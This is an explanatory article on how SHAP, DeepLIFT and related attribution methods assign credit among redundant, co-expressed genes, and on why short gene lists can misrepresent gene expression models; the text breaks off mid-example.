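# Sparse feature attribution in redundant systems: SHAP, DeepLIFT and the explanation of gene expression models

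## What does it mean to explain a model of gene expression?

Feature attribution techniques explain the output of a trained machine learning model by scoring how much each input, or feature, contributed to a prediction. Two of the best known are SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff, and DeepLIFT, which traces a neural network's output back to its inputs by comparison with a reference input. Biologists apply them to models that take in the activity of thousands of genes and predict, for instance, what kind of tumour a tissue sample came from. They often publish the result as a short list of the highest-scoring genes. An explanation is called sparse if it gives all but a few features zero or negligible weight. Critics object that sparse explanations misdescribe gene expression, because the activity of many genes rises and falls together and these genes carry the same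 information.

### Expression data and the models built on it

A cell expresses a gene when it copies the gene's DNA into RNA, usually to make a protein. Sequencing machines count the RNA copies of each gene, and the counts form an expression matrix with one row per sample and one column per gene. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, and expression matrices usually include most of them. A sample can be a single cell or a piece of tissue (a "bulk" sample), in which case the counts average over all the cells in it.

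Gene expression models commonly predict tumour type or drug response. *Studying Limits of Explainability by Integrated Gradients for Gene Expression Models* (Bontonou, Haget and colleagues, 2023) uses 9,680 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of tumour measurements. Each sample has readings for 16,335 genes and belongs to one of 33 cancer types, the rarest with only 36 samples. *Explainable AI for Cancer Drug Response Prediction* (Ciaperoni, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) starts from about 18,000 genes measured in cancer cell lines and predicts whether each line is sensitive, intermediate or resistant to a given drug. Models of single-cell data usually predict the cell's type. *Scaling transformers to high-dimensional sparse data* describes one such model and gives SHAP scores for 1,000 T cells.

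Bulk matrices tend to have far more genes than samples, which are the examples a model learns from. Single-cell matrices can have very large numbers of both genes and cells. The one in *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function* has about two million cells after filtering.

### Why genes rise and fall together

Some of the correlation between columns comes from regulation. Proteins called transcription factors switch genes on or off, and one factor may act on many genes. Genes that share regulators are called co-regulated. They often belong to the same pathway, a set of genes that together carry out a cellular process, so the cell needs their products at the same time.

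In tissue samples, genes can also correlate without shared regulation, because the samples differ in their mix of cell types. If one biopsy contains more immune cells than another, every gene that immune cells express strongly will measure higher in it. Bruns, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cell type heterogeneity in gene co-expression networks*, illustrate this with a simulation of 50 samples, two cell types and seven genes. Three of the genes responded to a treatment and should have correlated with each other. In the raw data their correlation was weak, while the marker genes of each cell type correlated strongly only because the mixture varied. After correction for the mixture, the markers' correlation vanished and the treatment genes' correlation became clear. In fat samples from a twin study, *Cell-Type Heterogeneity in Adipose Tissue Is Associated with Complex Traits* reports that 11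 of 13 groups of co-expressed genes tracked the proportions of cell types. A block of correlated genes in a bulk matrix may therefore reflect a regulatory unit, a cell type, or some of each, and a model trained on the matrix need not distinguish them.

### Two kinds of redundancy

In feature attribution, redundancy means that more than one feature provides the same information about an outcome. It is a property of measurements. Biologists also use the word for backup, where one gene can do the work of another that the cell has lost, and the two meanings are easily confused.

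Backup is best known among paralogs, genes that descend from the duplication of a single ancestor. In *Incomplete paralog compensation generates selective dependency on TRA2A in cancer*, Lee, Tangiyan and colleagues (2025) describe a typical pair. Most cells tolerate the loss of the gene TRA2A because its paralog TRA2B compensates, but some cancer cell lines do not tolerate it. Such pairs are a minority. In *Moderate prevalence and evolutionary causes of paralogous compensation in humans*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2026) disabled both members of 678 paralog pairs and combined the results with four earlier screens. In the median cell line, 3.6% of pairs showed backup, meaning that losing both genes harmed the cell more than the sum of the two separate losses. Earlier surveys found backup in 1.7% of random gene pairs. Across ten cell lines, 10–14% of paralog pairs showed backup at least once.

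Correlation is a poor guide to which paralogs back each other up. Shen and colleagues found that paralogs are more co-expressed than random pairs even where the screens detected no backup. Backup can also make the levels of two paralogs move in opposite directions. *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss* (Venkatesh, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) tested 5,128 links between the loss of one copy of a gene and the protein level of its paralog in 930 tumours. The paralog's protein level rose in 12% of cases and fell in 10%.

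A gene that is statistically replaceable in a model may be irreplaceable in the cell, and a cell can tolerate the loss of a gene whose expression is an excellent predictor. The dispute over sparse explanations is mostly about redundant measurements, so evidence that one gene can compensate for the loss of another does not settle it.

### Scores, lists and programs

A local attribution explains one prediction: for a sample *x*, each gene *g* gets a score φ_g(*x*), positive if the gene pushed the output up and negative if it pushed it down. To describe the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, researchers combine the local scores into a global one. The usual formula is the mean absolute score over all *N* samples:

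I_g = (1/N) Σ |φ_g(x)|

Taking absolute values before averaging matters because a gene that scores +2 in half the samples and −2 in the other half would otherwise average zero. Averaging still loses information. When Bontonou and colleagues ranked genes by their average score over all tumours, classification using the top genes was less accurate than when they ranked genes separately for each cancer type.

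A top-*k* list keeps the *k* genes with the highest global scores, where *k* is often 20 or 50. The main alternative is to report gene programs, which are sets of genes that act or vary together. Researchers take these programs from a pathway database or learn them from data. The simplest way to score a program is to add up the scores of its genes, as *From Black Box to Biological Insight* does for lung cancer.

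### The smallest set and the complete set

Long before SHAP, statisticians deciding which genes to keep in a model found that they could pursue two different goals. *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time* (Nilsson, Peña and colleagues, 2007) named them. Minimal-optimal selection means finding the smallest set of features that predicts the outcome as well as possible, and all-relevant selection means finding every feature that carries information about it.

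Minimal-optimal and all-relevant selection can differ with as few as three genes. Suppose genes A and B are independent and both informative about a disease, and a third gene, A', equals A plus a little noise. Once A is known, A' adds no information about the disease, so minimal-optimal selection keeps only A and B. All-relevant selection keeps all three because A' predicts the disease on its own.

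In the terms Nilsson and colleagues use, A and B are strongly relevant, because each carries information that no other feature supplies. A' is weakly relevant: it is informative given some subsets of the other features, but not given all of them. Their own example has this structure. A feature x₁ follows the class label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and x₂ is a noisy copy of x₁. The probability of the label given both works out as

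p(y | x₁, x₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−9x₁y/2))

and x₂ has dropped out of the formula. They proved that for any data with a realistic amount of noise the minimal-optimal set contains only strongly relevant features. The noise condition is doing real work here. If A' were a perfect copy, neither A nor A' would be strongly relevant, and {A, B} and {A', B} would be equally good minimal sets with nothing to choose between them.

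Leaving out A' improves prediction. Nilsson and colleagues trained classifiers on five such pairs, using between 10 and 100 examples, and those trained on only the five strongly relevant features made fewer errors than those trained on all ten. But the researchers argued that leaving out A' is a loss for biology, because a minimal set favours genes with a clean signal, and that depends partly on how well instruments can measure them. Many transcription factors play a part in cancer, but they are often present in amounts too small to measure well. If A' is a transcription factor and A is a downstream gene with a stronger signal, the minimal set includes A and omits the gene that matters more to a biologist.

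The complete set is much harder to find. Nilsson and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions about the data, deciding whether a single gene is weakly relevant can require a search through every subset of the others. In practice, researchers use approximations such as Boruta, an algorithm that keeps a gene only if it is repeatedly more useful to the model than the best of a set of randomly shuffled genes. *Robustness of Random Forest-based gene selection methods* (Kursa, 2014) compared Boruta with recursive feature elimination, a minimal-optimal method, on a leukaemia dataset of 3,051 genes and 38 samples. With the same measure of importance, elimination kept about 8 genes on average and Boruta about 446. Classifiers built on the two selections had nearly indistinguishable error rates, so the difference in size could not be inferred from their accuracy.

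### The case against short lists

Suppose a disease acts through one regulator that shifts 200 genes. All 200 carry the signal, each with its own noise, and five of them together may predict the disease about as well as the full set. A method that favors the smallest adequate list will return those five and omit most of the genes that carry the signal. A reader who takes the list as a description of the disease will think it involves only five genes. The problem grows with redundancy, because the more genes carry the signal, the smaller the fraction of them an adequate list needs to include. On this view, a short list is weak evidence that few genes are involved, and may even be a sign that many are.

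The tumour data of Bontonou and colleagues fit this description well. They scored genes with integrated gradients, a relative of DeepLIFT, and estimated that a logistic regression would make the same prediction from the 49 most important genes alone. Those 49 were sufficient but not necessary, because damaging the prediction required removing the top 817. A random draw of 800 genes from outside the top-ranked ones also classified the tumours well. Bontonou and colleagues concluded that the genes their method selected "are not important individually", and called for explanations at a "mesoscopic" scale, between the single gene and the whole cell.

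Li, Aziz and colleagues (2026) raise related objections in *Toward trustworthy virtual cells*, a roadmap for building reliable virtual cells, which are computer models meant to predict how a real cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change. They distinguish explanations by single features, by the model's internal representation, by programs, and by what would happen under an intervention, and they regard the later kinds as closer to mechanism. They warn that correlated genes, sparse counts and differences between experimental batches can all make single-feature attributions "unstable or misleading", and that a model may predict a response correctly while the attributions point to genes that "merely co-vary with the true drivers". They find explanations more informative when models recover programs. The passage gives no estimate of how often attributions go wrong, so it is better read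 as expert judgement than as a measurement.

Their complaint is that the genes on the list may be passengers, which is somewhat different from the complaint that short lists leave out informative genes. Both apply to a list that includes A, the downstream gene with the strong signal, but omits its regulator A'. Lengthening the list fixes only the omission. An all-relevant list would contain the regulator along with every passenger, and it would take an experiment to tell them apart. Li and colleagues describe a case where researchers did such an experiment. SHAP scores from a model of protein responses to drugs pointed to the gene AKR1C3 as a cause of drug resistance, and researchers then supported the idea by suppressing the gene in cells.

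Ciaperoni and colleagues object instead that scoring genes one at a time hides how they act in combination. They also chose Boruta over a minimal-optimal method to pick the genes for their model, reasoning that drug response may arise from partly redundant pathways. In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) attribute the underlying disagreement to different purposes. Information that two genes share is redundancy to remove when selecting features, but it can be part of the signal when interpreting a model, and both genes may then deserve credit for it.

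### Four places where sparsity can lie

Much of the argument depends on whether "sparse" describes the biology, the model, the attribution vector or the list shown to the reader. Sparsity in one of these does not guarantee sparsity in the next.

*Gene regulatory network structure informs the distribution of perturbation effects* (Aguirre, Spence and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that gene regulation is sparse, meaning that a typical gene has few direct regulators. In the experimental data it reanalyses, only 41% of 5,247 genetic perturbations had a measurable effect on the cell's overall expression. But in its simulated networks, 98.5% of the effects above a small threshold reached their target through intermediate genes. Sparse direct regulation can therefore produce a signal that is spread over many genes, and a short list of predictive genes need not resemble the short list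 of direct causes.

A model is sparse if it uses few of its inputs. Kursa also tested a regularised random forest, a set of decision trees trained with a penalty for each new gene it uses, and it kept between 4 and 20 genes on average, depending on the dataset. If such a model never uses A', an explanation of only what the model computes need not mention A'. Other models are dense. Logistic regression with the common L2 penalty, for example, shrinks the weights of all genes but rarely sets any to exactly zero.

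The attribution vector, the full set of scores for one prediction, can be sparser than the model. In the logistic regression of Bontonou and colleagues, a gene's score reflects its weight multiplied by how far its expression is from the average. A gene expressed at its average level scores zero for that sample, however heavily the model weights it.

Finally, a reported list of genes can be short even when neither the model nor its attributions are sparse. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, fitted 10,000 L2-penalised models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in mean accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 for the strongly penalised models in 73 of 100 splits of the data, but in no split for the weakly penalised ones. Bensmail then simulated a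 common reporting practice, averaging the attributions of several models and listing the top 50 genes. HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 simulated reports. Averaging the scores and keeping only the top 50 removed the gene, although the models had not discarded it.

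## Why are short explanations taken to be interpretable?

Researchers who cut a ranking of thousands of genes to the top 20 or 50 usually assume that readers will understand a short list better than a long one. Defenders of short lists point to the limits of human memory, the difficulty of estimating large models from small samples, and the cost of laboratory work. These are good reasons to want a short list, but none of them implies that a disease involves only a few genes.

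### How much a reader can hold in mind

The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, the information a person can use at one moment. Papers on explanation still cite this figure. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) start from it in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* and aim for explanations of no more than five to seven features. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), a paper on explaining predictions through typical examples, calls for experiments to find an equivalent number for tabular data, which nobody has yet established.

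Miller's limit applies to chunks, and one chunk can contain many items. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Later research lowered the limit (Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 for about four) but still measured it in chunks. A biologist who knows a pathway well may be able to think of its 50 genes as one item. Miller's argument therefore limits the number of ideas in an explanation more than the number of genes. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) takes a similar view and defines cognitive simplicity in terms of concepts instead of features. Readers can also look back at a published list, so memory limits matter most when they have to combine the items mentally, for example to work out what the model would predict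 for a new patient.

Evidence on whether people prefer simple explanations is mixed. Lage and colleagues cite research in which people favoured explanations that were both simple and probable. But the Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?* describes a study in which people wanted explanations of everyday events to include several causes. The commentary suggests that they had learned from experience that such events usually have more than one cause. Biologists may also have learned to expect several causes for a disease.

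### What people do with short explanations

Experiments on explanation length have measured whether people can predict a model's output (simulate it), whether they notice its mistakes, whether they trust it, and how quickly they work. Short explanations help with some of these but not others.

The clearest evidence for short explanations is that they can help people simulate a model, that is, predict its output. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression. In the main design, some participants had a model with two features, bathrooms and square footage, and others had one with eight. Some could see the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. For most of the apartments, the two models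 gave the same rounded prediction, so that any difference in behaviour would come from the presentation. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model simulated it best, while those who saw all eight coefficients did worse than people who saw none.

Being able to simulate the model did not help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, participants who could see the two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than participants with the eight-feature black box, although the model was more accurate than they were. Nor did they catch more errors. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not, and the number of features seemed to make little difference. The gap disappeared in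 the third experiment, where participants gave their own estimates before seeing the model's, and in the fourth when a message pointed out the odd layout. The coefficients had probably distracted participants from the apartment itself.

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested SHAP with 796 people. Participants saw bar charts of the most important features in two models of Airbnb prices and chose which model they thought would be more accurate in the real world. The charts listed between 1 and 19 features and showed SHAP scores, regression coefficients or, as a placebo, random numbers. The study found no evidence that the number of features affected people's answers. SHAP scores helped only modestly, with participants who saw them choosing correctly 61.6% of the time, against 54.8% for those who saw random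 numbers.

Longer explanations take longer to use. Lage and colleagues wrote sets of rules about the food preferences and medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed the 367 who remained after exclusions, mostly for failing practice questions. In the experiments on length, the rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines. Each extra line added about a second to the response time, though the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Length had no significant effect on accuracy, but Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so participants may have spent more time on harder rule sets instead of making more mistakes.

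The same experiments complicate the argument based on chunks. Each new concept slowed people by about six seconds, and they took longer when the rules defined a concept separately than when the rules left it implicit in a longer line. Grouping items under a name takes extra time if the reader must first learn the name. A biologist who already knows the pathways is presumably slowed less, but the experiments did not test this.

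Very short explanations can also lose the reader's trust. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (how truthfully they described the system) and completeness (how much of it they described). The system used 100 decision trees to choose songs. The least sound explanation replaced these with a single rule about one feature, such as loudness, and the three lowest trust ratings came from people who saw it. "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that," one of them said about loudness. People given the soundest and most complete explanations had three of the four best scores for understanding, while some of the worst scores came from people given sound but incomplete ones.

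With four or five people per group, this evidence is suggestive at best, but the distinction between incomplete and unsound explanations is useful for gene lists. A top-20 list is incomplete by design, and it becomes unsound only if the accompanying text implies that the model relies on those 20 genes alone.

More recent work still relies heavily on simulation. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares rule explanations with feature-weight explanations, at low and high complexity, by how well people predict the model's output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses the same measure for models that classify time series, but cautions that prediction is only one component of understanding. It also argues that researchers should check computed scores for explanations against human results instead of assuming that the two agree.

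The experiments on apartments, Airbnb listings, aliens and songs tested laypeople, and the longest list of features had 19 entries. A biologist choosing between a list of 50 genes and a list of 500 can learn little from these experiments.

### The bet on sparsity

The statistical argument would apply even to a reader with unlimited patience. With more genes than samples, an ordinary regression has infinitely many solutions that fit the data equally well. The lasso, a popular form of sparse regression, chooses among them by minimising

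(1/2N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σ_g β_g x_ig)² + λ Σ_g |β_g|

where x_ig is the expression of gene *g* in sample *i*. The left-hand term measures prediction error and the right-hand term is a penalty on the size of the coefficients. Because the penalty uses absolute values, the best solution usually sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

If only *k* of *d* possible features matter, the number of measurements needed to find them grows in proportion to *k* log *d*. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) takes this result from earlier work on signal recovery. For 10 genes out of 20,000, *k* log *d* is about 100. For 1,000 genes it is about 10,000, which is more than the 9,680 tumours that Bontonou and colleagues had. The true requirement also depends on the noise, but the comparison shows why sparsity is attractive when samples are scarce.

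In their 2001 textbook, the statisticians Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman used the term "bet on sparsity" for choosing a method that assumes most coefficients are zero. If the assumption is true, the method can find the nonzero coefficients. If it is false, little is lost, because any method that made no other assumption about structure would probably have failed on a small sample too. This is a sensible way to choose a method, but because sparsity is assumed from the outset, a short list of genes from the lasso is not evidence that few genes matter, especially as the lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest.

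### The illusion of sparsity

Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, set out to measure sparsity instead of assuming it. They used six well-known economic datasets with between 16 and 284 candidate predictors, on subjects such as industrial production, stock returns and murder rates. In their linear model, each candidate's coefficient follows a "spike-and-slab" rule:

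βᵢ = 0 with probability 1 − q

βᵢ ~ N(0, σ²γ²) with probability q

Here *q* is the probability that a predictor enters the model, so a low *q* means a sparse model. The noise variance is σ², and γ² controls how large the non-zero coefficients tend to be. A small γ² shrinks them towards zero, which prevents overfitting without removing any predictors. The economists treated all values of *q* between 0 and 1 as equally likely before calculating which values the data supported.

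Only the data on murder rates clearly favoured a sparse model. Two datasets favoured including every predictor, and one gave little evidence either way. For industrial production, the best value of *q* was about 0.23, which corresponds to about 30 of the 130 predictors. It was unclear which 30, since models with similar support used different predictors and none of the 130 was consistently excluded.

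Giannone and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is collinearity, meaning that many predictors carry similar information, so one can stand in for another. Expression data has the same redundancy. A researcher who insists on a small model will still get a list of predictors, but it will look more definite than the evidence warrants. Giannone and colleagues call this the "illusion of sparsity", and they found that clearer patterns of included and excluded predictors appeared when they looked only at models with a very low *q*.

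A sparse method can create an illusion of sparsity. In a simulated dataset where all 100 predictors had an effect, the lasso set many coefficients to zero because each effect was small, although their combined effect was not. In the real data, models with at most 5 or 10 predictors generally made worse predictions on new observations, except, again, for murder rates. Averaging many models usually worked better than choosing one small one. Nilsson and colleagues got better predictions by dropping features, but the features they dropped added nothing once the others were known, whereas each economic predictor may add a little.

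Fava and Lopes (2020) challenged an earlier version of the result in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, finding that the estimated pattern of sparsity changed with the prior, the assumption made about the coefficients before seeing the data. *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022) also found that the choice of prior strongly affected how sparse a model appeared. Giannone and colleagues concede that their method could perform poorly if their assumption about the non-zero coefficients is far from the truth. They fall back on the weaker claim that some reasonable priors do not lead to sparse models.

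*The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo* (2026) provides some evidence from finance for larger models. A prior that favoured small models made its asset pricing less accurate, although it still outperformed rival models. Data have not settled a conclusion that changes with the prior, so the disagreement over priors weakens any claim that economic data are truly dense, but it does not support the claim that they identify one short list of variables.

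Sparsity also depends on the units of description. Suppose that an outcome depends only on the first principal component, the weighted sum of all the predictors that captures the most variation. The model has one term when written in components, but as many terms as there are predictors when written in the original variables. A disease that acts through one program of 200 genes is likewise one entry in a list of programs and 200 in a list of genes. Giannone and colleagues warn that a researcher who has seen the data can always construct a transformation that makes the model sparse, so a claim of sparsity is meaningful only if the units were fixed beforehand. Pathways from a database meet this condition more easily than programs fitted to the outcome.

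### The cost of an experiment

The practical argument for short explanations is the hardest to dispute, because testing even one candidate, such as the drug-resistance gene AKR1C3, takes an experiment in cells. A laboratory that can run only ten such experiments needs ten candidates, and a ranking of 16,000 genes is of little use until someone decides where to cut it off. Large screens ease this limit, as the 5,247 perturbations reanalysed by Aguirre and colleagues show, but follow-up work on individual genes remains slow.

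A list made for choosing experiments ranks hypotheses to test, and its length depends on the budget. Leaving out co-regulated genes can even help, since testing ten genes from one group may amount to testing the same idea ten times. But if the one gene chosen to represent the group is a passenger rather than a cause, the experiment fails, and the laboratory may abandon a group that contains the real cause.

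### From a preference to a definition

Sun and colleagues defend short explanations more carefully, by separating sparse decisions from sparse models. Their first count is the smallest number of features that must change from a person's actual values to typical reference values to flip the prediction. If a bank's model rejects an applicant who has no credit history, and changing that one fact would reverse the decision, the count is 1 however many features the model uses. Their second count is the smallest number of the person's actual values that must replace reference values to produce the prediction. Both counts were usually low, even for models that were not sparse.

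An explanation of this kind is both short and completely faithful because it answers a precise question. In redundant data, though, the number of features needed to preserve a prediction can differ greatly from the number needed to damage it. Bontonou and colleagues found a similar gap in their tumour data, where preserving a prediction took far fewer genes than damaging it.

Other researchers treat sparseness as a virtue in itself and grade explanations by it. A common measure is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. With the absolute scores of *M* features in order from smallest to largest, a₁ to a_M, it is

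G = Σᵢ (2i − M − 1) aᵢ / (M Σᵢ aᵢ)

The index is 0 if all features have equal scores and close to 1 if a single feature has all the credit. When *k* of *M* features share the credit equally and the rest get none, it equals 1 − *k*/*M*. Suppose a model of 1,000 genes relies equally on 200 of them. An explanation that divides the credit equally among all 200 has an index of 0.8, and one that divides it equally among only five has an index of 0.995. The wrong explanation has the higher index because the index measures only how concentrated the scores are, not whether they reflect what the model computes.

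Sparseness can also be a training target. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) explained a language model that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease. They graded six attribution methods on sparseness and two measures of stability, then trained a network to produce a combined explanation, with sparseness as one term in its objective. They also reported sparseness as a result, but because the network was trained for it, this result is little evidence about whether the disease, or even the model, depends on few features.

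Karakaya and Ercetin go further and make sparsity part of the definition of the task. They study LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that estimate feature scores by repeatedly querying a model with some of its inputs masked. "Explanations are often expected to be sparse," they write, so they assume that only *k* of the *d* true scores are non-zero, with *k* much smaller than *d*. The explainer must identify the set of features with non-zero scores, which they call the support, and any other answer counts as an error. Identifying the right set takes log₂ C(d, k) bits, where C(d, k) is the number of possible sets. That is about 121 bits for 10 genes out of 20,000 and about 1,600 for 200 genes. They prove that if an explanation requires more information per query than each query can supply, the probability of error approaches 1 as the number of queries grows, whatever the algorithm.

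Short explanations have an advantage because a method can recover them with fewer queries. But this holds only if the model has a small support, and an L2-penalised regression on gene expression generally does not. Even when a small support exists, the definition does not account for redundancy. If the correct set is {A, B}, replacing A with its near-copy A' counts as just as much of a failure as replacing it with an unrelated gene.

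## Do SHAP and DeepLIFT search for the smallest sufficient set of genes?

Neither method searches for the smallest sufficient set. Karakaya and Ercetin had to assume that only a few scores are non-zero, because nothing in the definitions of SHAP or DeepLIFT requires it. Both methods divide the whole prediction among the inputs, so if two genes do the same job in a model, both usually get a share. Other methods do search for small sufficient sets, and the case against short lists applies more directly to them. SHAP results are often sparse too, but this comes from the model, the software settings and the way people report the scores.

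### How SHAP divides a prediction

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who contribute in different combinations. The players join one at a time, each is credited with whatever their arrival adds, and the final share is the average over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this rule to machine learning under the name SHAP. The players are the features, and the winnings are the model's output. The score of feature *i* is

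φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where *M* is the number of features, the sum runs over every subset *S* that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the expected output given only the features in *S*. The second bracket is the amount that *i* adds to *S*. The first is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Shapley showed that only this rule meets four conditions, or axioms. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the difference between the prediction and the output expected with no features known. Symmetry requires two features that add the same amount to every subset to get the same score. The dummy axiom requires a feature that never adds anything to get a score of zero. Additivity requires the scores for a sum of two games to equal the sums of the scores for each.

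Lundberg and Lee use a slightly different list of properties. Their "local accuracy" is the same as efficiency, and "missingness" means that features absent from the input score zero. "Consistency" means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score does not fall. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three properties. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the proof takes *v* as given. How to fill in the missing features is a separate choice, and it affects how correlated genes share credit.

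None of these axioms requires an explanation to have few non-zero scores, and in redundant models they can rule out such an explanation. If a model treats genes A and A' as interchangeable, symmetry gives them equal scores and efficiency makes those scores add up to their joint credit. Crediting A alone would leave fewer non-zero scores, but it would violate symmetry.

Lundberg and Lee's comparison with LIME makes the absence of a sparsity term explicit. LIME, the method of *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains a prediction by fitting a simple model *g* to the original model's outputs on altered versions of the input. It minimises

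L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where *L* measures how badly *g* matches the original model *f*, π sets how much each altered input counts, and Ω is a penalty on complexity, such as the number of features in *g*. Lundberg and Lee worked out which choices would make the solution equal the Shapley values. For the penalty, the answer is Ω(*g*) = 0. For the weights it is

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z|) × |z| × (M − |z|) ]

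where |*z*| is the number of features left in place and C(*M*, |*z*|) is the number of ways to choose them. The weights are largest for inputs that keep nearly all the features or hardly any.

They also checked whether people divide credit in the same way. In one test, 52 people read a story in which three men earned money according to the best score any of them achieved. The first man answered five questions correctly, the second four and the third none, so they earned $5. The first man's score was sufficient by itself, but the Shapley values are still $3, $2 and $0 because the second man would have earned $4 if the first had not been there. People's answers matched SHAP much more closely than the other methods tested. One story is limited evidence, but it suggests that people can find it natural to credit someone whose contribution was not needed for the outcome.

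### How DeepLIFT traces a prediction back

DeepLIFT works inside a neural network. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compare the network's response to the actual input with its response to a reference input chosen by the user. For images the reference may be a blank picture, and for gene expression it could be an average profile. If Δ*t* is the resulting difference in some neuron's activation, DeepLIFT divides it among that neuron's inputs so that

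Σᵢ C(Δxᵢ, Δt) = Δt

Here C(Δ*x*ᵢ, Δ*t*) is the contribution of input *i*. Shrikumar and colleagues call this property "summation-to-delta", and it does the same job as efficiency.

DeepLIFT uses multipliers to trace the output back to the genes. A multiplier is an input's contribution divided by that input's difference from the reference, so it resembles a slope measured over a finite distance. Because multipliers combine from layer to layer as derivatives do in the chain rule, a single backward pass can score every input.

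The multipliers come from a few local rules. In a weighted sum, each input contributes its weight times its difference from the reference. For a nonlinear step with one input, such as a ReLU (which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero), the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δ*y*/Δ*x*, the change in the step's output divided by the change in its input.

The Rescale rule can go wrong when two inputs work together. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two genes' expression values, which are 3 and 2, and the reference value is 0 for both. The output is 2, and setting either gene to 0 would reduce it to 0, so both genes are necessary. But in the network that Shrikumar and colleagues use to compute the minimum, the Rescale rule gives the first gene 0 and the second gene 2. This sparse explanation includes only one gene, while the smallest sufficient set contains both.

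Shrikumar and colleagues regard this as a fault and designed a second rule, RevealCancel, to correct it. RevealCancel separates the positive and negative influences on a neuron. It gives each group the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds after the other, which is a Shapley calculation with two players. Under this rule, both genes in the example score 1.

The fault also appeared in a test on simulated DNA. The sequences were 200 letters long and contained up to three copies of the short patterns, called motifs, that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. One task was to detect whether both kinds of motif were present. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule sometimes missed the relevance of TAL1, and using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected this. When a sequence contained several TAL1 motifs, DeepLIFT spread the credit across all of them, although one copy would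 have been enough for a positive label.

Shrikumar and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Shapley values, in which "including" an input means changing it from its reference value to its actual one. Lundberg and Lee had already drawn this connection, arguing that DeepLIFT approximates SHAP values when the reference is the average input, assuming that the features are independent and the network is linear. They combined the two methods in Deep SHAP, which computes Shapley values for small components of a network and passes them backwards as DeepLIFT does.

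A single average reference turned out to be a poor choice for nonlinear models. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, compare the input *x* with many real samples *b*, one at a time, and average the results over the set *D* of those samples:

φ(f, x) = (1/|D|) Σ_b φ(f, x, b)

They show that the interventional Shapley value, which fills in missing features independently of the known ones, is an average of this kind.

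According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SHAP scores depend only on the function a model computes, whereas DeepLIFT scores also depend on the network's structure, so they can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

### Two genes that do the same job

A small example shows how sharing credit differs from finding a minimal set. Let a model compute

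f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

and explain its output when both genes are at 1, with a reference of 0 for both. Either gene alone is enough to produce the full output of 1. This is saturation, and Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT partly to deal with it.

| Method | Score of gene 1 | Score of gene 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
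| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in a gene. With both genes at 1, their sum is well above the output's ceiling, so a tiny change has no effect. Leave-one-out sets one gene to zero and measures how much the output falls. It doesn't fall, because the other gene keeps it at 1. A biologist relying on either method would conclude that neither gene matters.

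The Shapley value considers two orders. Whichever gene joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each averages 0.5.

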